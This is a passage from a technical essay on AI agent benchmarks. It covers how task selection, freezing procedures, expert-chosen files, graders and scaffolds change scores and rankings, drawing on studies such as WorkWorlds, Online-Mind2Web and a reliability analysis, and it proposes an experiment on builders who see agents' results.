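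| Scheme | What is fixed | When | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIBenchmark | Tasks, graders, limits and models | Hours before the measured runs | The project's coordinator |
| Vaccaro's template | Models, prompts, limits, exclusions and analysis | Before data collection | The researchers |
| SMT-COMP 2026 | Solvers, then a random draw of problems | June 10, then after the next stock-market opening | Entrants, then organizers |
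| SAT Competition 2026 | Selection program, new problems, then solvers | March 17, April 19 and April 26 | Organizers for the program, entrants for the rest |
| Model Counting Competitions | 100 public and 100 private problems per track | Public half by the testing phase; private half secret until the final evaluation | Organizers |

Some competitions use entrants' results to choose problems. MiniZinc Challenge (2026) selects only problems that at least one participating solver can finish in a reasonable time. This is the "A or B solves it" filter from the earlier table, applied to the same solvers that are being ranked. Its effect is mild when many different solvers take part, but it discards problems that none of them can solve in that time.

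A simpler safeguard is to use every available task. The organizers of CHC-COMP, which tests solvers used in checking software, had helped develop two of the entries. To address the concern about a conflict of interest, Bajzi and Britikov (2026) ran every solver on all available problems. Where a full run is impractical, organizers can publish their task-selection program and its random seed, as CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* (2026) did for a competition on formulas with yes-or-no variables. Its seed was 2026, so there is little reason to suspect that the organizers tried many seeds and kept a favorable one.

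Copying the SMT-COMP order is harder for AI agents, because a company can change a hosted model without changing its name. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* could fix a dated version for only one of its six models. But a builder could still write 500 tasks, record which agents will take part, and then choose 100 of the tasks by public random draw. The builder would then have no say in which of the 500 tasks the agents faced.

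### Allowing pilots without letting them choose the tasks

The main argument against a strict freeze is that pilot runs with agents reveal broken tasks and vague grading. Human testers and scripts miss some of these faults, such as the unhelpful error messages in AGIBenchmark.

A builder can get most of the benefit of trial runs without testing ranked agents on the real tasks. To test the software and the general grading rules, the builder can run any agent, including one that will be ranked, on tasks that will later be discarded. The builder can also run an agent outside the comparison, preferably from a different model family, on the real tasks. If this run exposes a vague instruction, the builder should look for the same fault in every task, including those the agent passed. Otherwise, the repairs will mostly help agents that fail in the same places.

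Some faults will appear only after the freeze. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting information, found a flaw in its measurements on two earlier tests. A dated amendment, filed before the researchers read any output from the third test, added a new scoring method and kept all the original measures. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) requires researchers to keep results separate after any repair that changes how they read or score the answers. Both approaches allow corrections but let a reader see what the scores would have been without them.

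### Replacing tasks on live websites

Websites change after the freeze, so a list of live tasks needs replacement rules. The builder can write several reserve tasks for each group and fix their order in the deposited file. Shortly before the runs, a person checks every task. If a task depends on a product that has disappeared, the next reserve task from that group replaces it, and all agents get the same new list. For travel tasks, the file can specify "the second Friday after the run" instead of a date that will pass.

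Checks that tasks still work should cover every task on a schedule, not only the tasks an agent has just failed. When a website breaks halfway through testing, the fairest rule is to remove the affected task for every agent, including those that had already passed it. This discards some valid results, but all agents are still compared on the same tasks.

When a new agent arrives six months later, many tasks may have changed, which makes it harder to compare with the older agents. The builder can rerun the older agents on the updated list, or compare the new agent with them only on the tasks that have not changed. Rerunning the older agents is expensive and may be impossible if a company has retired a model. Using only the unchanged tasks makes the comparison noisier because there are fewer of them.

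### Secrecy and the choices that remain

A public task list that never changes can enter training data, as happened with SWE-bench. Keeping the tasks private and publishing only a hash of them delays this, but outsiders then cannot inspect the tasks for faults until the builder releases them. Testing a hosted model also sends the tasks to the company that runs it. Releasing half of the tasks, as in the model-counting competitions, lets outsiders judge the tasks' quality while the private half determines the ranking. The builder still needs new tasks once the private half becomes public.

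Even when the task list is secret and frozen, developers can still choose the settings that agents run with. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 50 tasks from OSWorld with the same scaffold each time. It scored 33.6% at low reasoning effort, 57.6% at medium and 59.6% at high. A developer who chose a rival's effort setting could therefore move its score by up to 26 points without changing the task list. Aggarwal and colleagues had also picked the 50 tasks to reproduce the scores of agents they had already tested, so the list was not independent of agents.

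The number of attempts matters less for a reliable agent, but it can still change which of two closely scored agents ranks higher. If an agent's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, reporting the best of five runs adds about 2 points on average. A builder can prevent this inflation by fixing the number of runs and reporting their mean. For reasoning effort, where no single setting is obviously right, Vaccaro's template suggests listing all the settings in advance and reporting the results for each.

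## Whether task construction changes which agents look strong

Freezing a task list is worth the effort mainly if a different list could have put a different agent ahead. The studies described so far differ on how often that happens. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with a model usually lowered that model's rank, and GPT-4o and GUI-R1-3B swapped ranks between WebFactory's live and imitation websites. But when Huang reweighted SWE-bench Verified, only one of 45 comparisons changed by more than uncertainty could explain. The closest thing to a controlled test keeps the tasks the same and changes the accompanying files.

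### WorkWorlds

*WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) rebuilds a pharmaceutical company from records that a real company donated. Each simulated employee has a "seat", which determines the files and systems an agent in that job can use. Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, turned events from the company's history into eight tasks, such as auditing a supplier's change or assessing a product's shelf life. The tasks have 72 grading criteria in total.

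Many benchmarks give an agent only the files its task needs. In one condition, experts imitated this by picking files for each task, typically nine. In the other, the agent could open everything the employee could see, which was 775 files in some seats. The request, criteria, grader, agent settings and computing budget were the same in both conditions.

Hua and Lian tested Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in a different scaffold. Each agent attempted every task four times with all the files and twice with each expert's selection, for 192 runs in total.

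| Measure | Files an expert chose | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed, all agents | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Needed evidence found, all agents | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, criteria passed | 85.8% | 79.5% |
| Grok 4.6, criteria passed | 78.1% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, criteria passed | 66.7% | 59.7% |
| Opus's lead over Grok | 7.7 points | 14.2 points |
| Grok's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.4 points | 5.6 points |

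The experts' selections raised the pass rate by 8.7 points, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 15.6, which is wide because there are only eight tasks. Agents did better mostly because they found the evidence more often. Once they had read it, they passed 82.7% of criteria with the experts' files and 84.2% with all the files. Hua and Lian conclude that finding evidence more often explains the whole difference in pass rates. Their calculation assumes that the evidence agents missed would have been as easy to use as the evidence they found, which may not be true if agents tend to miss the evidence for harder criteria.

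The agents ranked in the same order in both conditions, but the gaps between them changed. Opus's lead over Grok was almost twice as large when the agents had to search for files themselves. Hua and Lian suggest that Opus is better at finding evidence and that a benchmark does not measure this advantage when an expert does the searching. GPT-5.6 Sol does not fit this explanation well. The experts' files raised its rate of finding evidence by 22.3 points, more than for either rival, but its pass rate rose by only 6.9 points.

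The change in Opus's lead could also be due to chance. Hua and Lian give no interval for it, but a rough one, treating every result as independent, is about −3 to 16 points. In three of the eight tasks, which agent came first depended on the files. This is also weak evidence, because an agent's score on a single task rests on as few as 20 results, so one result can shift it by 5 points.

Hua and Lian also report that switching from one expert's files to the other's changed a task's pass rate by 6.6 points on average. They compare this with the 19.8-point gap between the best and worst agents and conclude that a score depends substantially on who prepared the files. However, the two experts chose the same files for three of the eight tasks. One of these, the shelf-life assessment, had the largest difference, 13.3 points, or four results out of 30. That difference must be run-to-run variation,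 since the agents had identical files.

Noise could also explain the rest. If each result were an independent draw at its task's pass rate, two identical sets of files would differ by about 6.6 points on average with this many runs. The actual noise could be somewhat smaller or larger, because criteria differ in difficulty and results within a run tend to be correlated. Either way, the 6.6 points are not good evidence that changing the expert matters.

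A mistake during preparation is more convincing evidence. For a task called "authority response", the second expert left out a document that all 14 criteria depended on. A check before the measured runs caught the omission, and the expert added the file. Without that check, agents given that expert's files would have had little chance of doing well on the task.

Expert selection can also make a task harder. In "validation defense", agents found the evidence equally often in both conditions, but the share of criteria they passed was 13 points lower with the experts' files. Hua and Lian think the experts may have left out related records that an agent needed to understand the evidence.

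The researchers refined the criteria after exploratory runs, in which the experts read agents' outputs without knowing which model had produced them, and fixed them before the measured runs. Refining the criteria is unlikely to explain the lower pass rate with all the files, because both conditions used the same criteria. It could still have affected the gaps between agents if the exploratory outputs came from only some of them, and Hua and Lian do not name the models used in those runs.

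The experiment varies the files while keeping the tasks the same. In the covariance identity, this changes p, an agent's chance of success, but not π, a task's chance of inclusion. The experiment therefore shows how tidying up a task can change scores, but not what would happen if two builders chose different tasks.

### From WebVoyager to Online-Mind2Web

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) changed the tasks in their comparison of web agents, *An Illusion of Progress?*, but they also changed much else. Several developers had reported scores near 90% on WebVoyager, and the researchers suspected that the benchmark was too easy. They built a simple agent that writes a Google query, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there, without using the website further. It solved 51% of 100 tasks sampled from WebVoyager.

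Xue and colleagues' replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, compared with 15 websites in WebVoyager. They first checked 650 tasks from the crowdsourced Mind2Web collection and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. The final list contains 167 of the original tasks, 24 rewritten ones, 34 from an earlier update called Mind2Web-Live and 75 new ones. They excluded websites with strong protection against bots.

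The benchmark's difficulty levels are based on the number of steps a person needed. It has 83 easy tasks (up to 5 steps), 143 medium tasks (6 to 10) and 74 hard tasks (11 or more). The simple search agent solved only 22% of a sample split almost evenly between the levels, or about 23% when its results are weighted by each level's share of the benchmark.

Xue and colleagues then tested six agents and had at least two people grade every attempt. They had also developed an automatic grader, WebJudge, and used it with two language models to grade the same attempts.

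| Agent | Human graders | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |

SeeAct dates from early 2024, and three newer agents scored less than 3 points below it. With 300 tasks, a gap that small could easily be due to chance, so the result suggests a lack of progress rather than a decline.

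On WebVoyager, Browser Use's developers reported a score of 89.1%, and OpenAI reported 87% for Operator. On Online-Mind2Web, Operator led by 31 points. The new tasks may not explain the whole change, because the graders and search rules changed too. People replaced WebVoyager's automatic grader, and Xue and colleagues started each agent on the relevant website and told it not to use Google Search. The WebVoyager scores also came from the developers' own tests, and Browser Use's developers had dropped 55 tasks and reviewed only the runs recorded as failures.

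The grader alone probably does not explain Browser Use's drop from 89.1% to 30.0%. When Xue and colleagues graded the new attempts using WebVoyager's method with GPT-4o, the grades matched human judgments on 71.3% of Browser Use's results. Even if every mismatch were a failed attempt that GPT-4o had passed, the agent would have scored about 59%. On that estimate, the grader could account for at most half of the drop. The rest could come from the tasks, the search rule or the developers' own procedures. Running the same agents on both task lists, with the same graders and search rule, would have separated these causes.

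Operator scored 68.6% on the revised WebVoyager from Akkil and colleagues, much closer to its 61.3% on Online-Mind2Web than to the 87% OpenAI reported. However, the revision changed both the tasks and the rules, so this result doesn't separate their effects either.

The mix of easy and hard tasks also affected which agent came first on Online-Mind2Web. Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks, compared with 83.1% for Operator. Judging from the totals, Operator completed about 53% of the remaining tasks and Claude about 43%. Claude would have come first overall if easy tasks had made up more than about 57% of the benchmark instead of 28%. However, its lead on the easy tasks could be chance, since it amounts to six tasks out of 83.

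### Where web agents stand now

Current agents score close to the maximum on Online-Mind2Web. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% using screenshots alone. The same model scored 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, another test of browser use. Depending on the benchmark, a reader could conclude that web browsing is almost solved or that agents still fail about a third of the time.

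The highest score in Steel's *Online-Mind2Web*, a list of published results, is Browser Use's 97.0%. The list warns that this score is not directly comparable with OpenAI's because different automatic graders scored the two. In the earlier tests, changing the model behind WebJudge moved Operator's score by 13.5 points on the same attempts. A 4-point lead across different graders is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better.

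Agents that control a whole desktop have improved as quickly. Aggarwal and colleagues list four models with reported scores of 78.7% to 86.1% on OSWorld-Verified, above the human reference score of 72.4%. When they ran their own tests on selected tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.6% on OSWorld and 76.9% on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0.

### Rankings that barely change

Some studies have found that agent rankings change little when the tasks change. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents behave in a team, for example when a colleague pushes for an unsafe shortcut. It uses 94 tasks based on real records, such as accident reports and clinical cases, and 146 adapted from existing benchmarks and datasets. The adapted tasks were 10.7 points harder, but 25 model configurations ranked almost identically on the two sets. The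 rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.92, which means that about 96% of pairs of configurations were in the same order on both.

This is good evidence that tasks from different sources can produce the same ranking. But one team adapted both groups of tasks, using the same kinds of scripted teammates and the same scoring rules, so the result doesn't show how much rankings would differ if independent teams built the tasks. The configurations' overall scores also ranged from about 19% to 82%, and agents that far apart are easy to rank.

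The benchmark also has an unusual solvability filter. Wu and colleagues score each model only on tasks it can solve alone, to avoid mistaking a lack of skill for poor teamwork. The task set therefore differs between models. When they estimated the missing results and scored every model on the same tasks, the ranking changed little.

Other evidence comes from shortening existing benchmarks. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga tested keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed. Ndzomga chose the tasks without using results from the agents whose ranking was being predicted, then compared the short version's ranking with the full benchmark's. The table shows averages over eight benchmarks.

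| Tasks kept | Average rank correlation with the full benchmark |
|---|---|
| Those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed | 0.91 |
| Those with the highest pass rates | 0.89 |
| A random selection | 0.82 |
| Those with the lowest pass rates | 0.64 |

The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven of the eight benchmarks. On those seven, the correlation averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87. The rule was impractical on the eighth, SciCode, because only about four of its tasks were in the right range.

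Keeping only the hardest tasks distorted the ranking most, so filtering out tasks that agents can already do is risky. Much of this distortion was probably noise, because when nearly every agent fails nearly every task, a few lucky successes can decide the order.

Absolute scores were harder to predict than rankings. Ndzomga measured the score predictions with R², where 1 is a perfect prediction. With the best selection method for each benchmark, R² averaged 0.90 when one agent's score was predicted from the scores of all the others. It fell to 0.65 for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, while the rank correlation was still 0.92. A developer could therefore use a short benchmark to rank a new agent roughly, but shouldn't rely on it to estimate how often the agent succeeds.

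The number of tasks needed to preserve agent rankings depends on the benchmark. Aggarwal and colleagues looked for the smallest selections that kept a rank correlation of at least 0.95 for agents not used in choosing the tasks. They needed 50 of 295 tasks for OSWorld, but 52 of 63 for OSWorld 2.0.

### Why matching the full benchmark is not enough

A short version that reproduces the full benchmark's ranking also reproduces any bias in it. In the first example, B leads A by 13 points only because the benchmark leaves out half of the X tasks. A perfect short version would show the same 13-point lead, so it would be just as wrong about the population as the full benchmark.

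Ndzomga accepts that benchmark tasks are "a convenience sample" and that running more of them does not remove the bias, but argues that rankings are still safer than scores because stretching or shifting every score in the same way preserves their order. That is true of uniform changes, but selection bias often affects agents differently, as it does with A and B.

Selecting tasks by past pass rates can also hide a new agent's strengths. If the agent can complete a kind of task that almost all earlier agents failed, the 30–70% rule has already removed those tasks. Ndzomga recommends returning to the full benchmark after a large jump in capability, which would reveal the new skill if the full benchmark tests it.

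These methods are also designed to match the full ranking. A developer who wants a particular agent to win can instead look for a selection that favors it, as in the forecasting study.

User ratings offer a way to check benchmark results. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared changes in coding agents' scores on seven benchmarks with changes in users' ratings of the agents on similar kinds of work. The correlation was 0.66 when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet and −0.11 when GPT-5 replaced Claude 4 Sonnet. With only seven benchmarks, even a correlation of 0.66 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9, so these figures are weak evidence of how well benchmarks predict users' opinions.

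The ranking of the best agents may be unreliable even before anyone changes the tasks. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the scores of neighboring agents in SWE-bench Verified's top ten differ by less than the errors in its tests. Correcting those errors reordered neighboring agents no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's successes did.

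Dong, Zhan and Hu also show that changing the scoring rule can make differently ranked agents tie on the same tasks. ALE-Bench measures solutions with a contest score, which separates the top ten agents, but they all tie if a run counts as a success whenever it beats the median human.

### How much comes from tasks and how much from scaffolds

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much different parts of a test contribute to uncertainty in the ranking. The Stanford-led team analyzed 30,859 attempts, mostly from nine benchmarks on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. For the ranking of models on one benchmark, they calculate

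reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/s + R/(n × s))

where n is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. M is the variance in performance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. T measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, S measures how much they differ in which scaffolds suit them, and R is the remaining variation. A reliability of 1 means that another test of the same kind would put the models in the same order. Adding tasks shrinks T/n and R/(n × s), but S/s stays the same.

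The benchmarks ranked complete agents (a model plus its scaffold) much more reliably than models alone. Reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for agents and 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models. Agreement was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web is wide, from 0.004 to 0.577, because the data cover only 13 models and two scaffolds.

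Claude Sonnet 4 completed 36.7% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks with the SeeAct scaffold and 40.0% with Browser Use, according to the leaderboard's pages for each scaffold. The difference is only ten tasks, but it could easily change the order of models with similar scores.

Pooling all nine benchmarks allows a more direct comparison of tasks and scaffolds. Suppose someone wants to rank models on agent work in general but tests them on a single benchmark with 100 tasks and one scaffold. With the team's average estimates, the pooled formula gives a reliability of about 0.45 and divides the error as follows.

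| Source of error in the model ranking | Share |
|---|---|
| Some models suit this benchmark better than others | 36% |
| Some models suit this scaffold better on every benchmark | 17% |
| Some models suit this scaffold better on this benchmark | 41% |
| Which 100 tasks happened to be on the list, plus leftover variation | 5% |

Scaffolds therefore contribute more than half of the error, and task sampling contributes very little. The exact shares are uncertain, especially those for scaffolds, because few models have results with several scaffolds.

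The choice of tasks can still matter, because the 5% is only the error from drawing one set of 100 tasks instead of another from the same source. If the builder's method favors some models, every such set has the same bias, and that bias is included in the 36%. The 36% also includes real differences in skill, such as a model being better at programming than at shopping, and the analysis cannot separate these from the bias.

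Using several benchmarks averages out some of these advantages. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Combining benchmarks could also reduce selection bias if their builders did not all favor the same models. If they all used similar filters or chose tasks that were easy to grade, the shared bias would remain.

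Hardy and colleagues compared models' average scores on the Princeton leaderboard with the same models' results on four benchmarks outside the analysis, which gives some idea of how well separate builders' rankings agree. Kendall's τ averaged 0.46, so about 73% of model pairs were in the same order. It rose to 0.79, or about 89% of pairs, when they replaced the average scores with estimates that adjusted for the tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks each model had been tested on. Much of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from uneven testing. But three of the four comparisons had only six or seven models, and the improvement was not statistically conclusive on any single benchmark.

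Hardy and colleagues warn that "a benchmark can be reliable but invalid". Their method measures how consistently a procedure ranks models, so a procedure that favors the same model every time can score well.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have had independent human teams build task sets for the same work, with only some teams allowed to see agents' results. *EvalBuilder*, in which language models write the tasks, comes closest. Each builder has 16 hours to write a cheaper substitute for an existing benchmark. During that time, it can repeatedly test some models on its drafts and revise the tasks to match the original benchmark's ranking. The researchers then test those models, and others whose results the builder never saw, on the finished set.

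Testing on unseen models can reveal whether a builder has fitted the tasks to the models it knew. But every builder sees some results, so there is no blind group for comparison. The target is also an existing benchmark's ranking, which may itself be biased. To measure the effect of seeing agents' results, an experiment would need a design more like this:

1. Write one description of a workflow, such as finding, buying and returning goods in an online shop. Fix the websites, the stages, the number of tasks in each stage and the format of the grader.
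2. Recruit 24 teams and randomly assign 12 to work blind. The other 12 can see the results of three agents on their draft tasks.
3. Have every team write 100 tasks and keep every draft it discards.
4. Have outsiders check all the tasks and repair broken ones under the same rules, without knowing which teams wrote them or how any agent did.
5. Run six agents on all 24 sets with the same scaffolds, graders and limits. Three are the agents that the sighted teams saw, and three are agents that no team saw.

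The main result would be the performance gap between the three agents the sighted teams saw and the three they did not. If sighted teams tended to keep tasks that the visible agents failed, those agents would do worse relative to the others on the sighted teams' sets than on the blind teams' sets. If the teams tended to drop those tasks as broken, the visible agents would do better. The two habits could cancel out across teams, so the analysis should report each team's result as well as the average.

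To help explain any difference, researchers could run the agents on the discarded drafts and check whether each team had been more likely to keep tasks that a particular agent passed or failed. They could then estimate the covariance in the identity, though the estimate would leave out ideas that a team never wrote down.

Differences among the 12 blind teams would also show how much the gaps between agents depend on who writes the tasks, even when nobody has seen a result. Separating this effect from run-to-run noise would require several runs of each agent on the same tasks. The comparison of experts in WorkWorlds lacks the repeated runs needed to do this.

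The number of teams matters as much as the number of tasks. Suppose two equally good agents get different results on 36% of tasks, and teams' choices shift the gap between the agents with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 12 teams in each group and 100 tasks per team, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point effect on the gap. With 6 teams in each group and 50 tasks per team, the effect would have to be about 16 points for the same chance of detection. Averaging over three agents on each side would help somewhat, but a small experiment that found no difference would not rule out a bias large enough to reverse close rankings.

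The full design requires 14,400 runs, before any repeats. These would cost about $13,000 at $0.92 per task, the median cost Ndzomga reports for Online-Mind2Web. The leaderboard's *Online Mind2Web* page now carries a warning that its reported costs are overstated, though newer agents may cost more to run. Paying people to write and check 2,400 tasks would probably be more expensive. Hua and Lian spent about $18,000 on eight long tasks, including roughly $13,000 paid to experts.

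Researchers would also need a sample of real demand to learn which group's task sets match it more closely. They could ask randomly chosen shoppers to record for a week what they want to do online, without mentioning agents, and turn a random sample of those errands into tasks. Without that sample, the experiment could show that seeing results changes the ranking, but not that blind teams produce a better one.

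A cheaper version could use EvalBuilder's system. Researchers would give every language-model builder the same workflow description and withhold agents' results from half of them. The builders should come from different model families than the agents under test, since a model may do better on tasks it built. The experiment would still measure how language models respond to seeing results, and human teams might respond differently.
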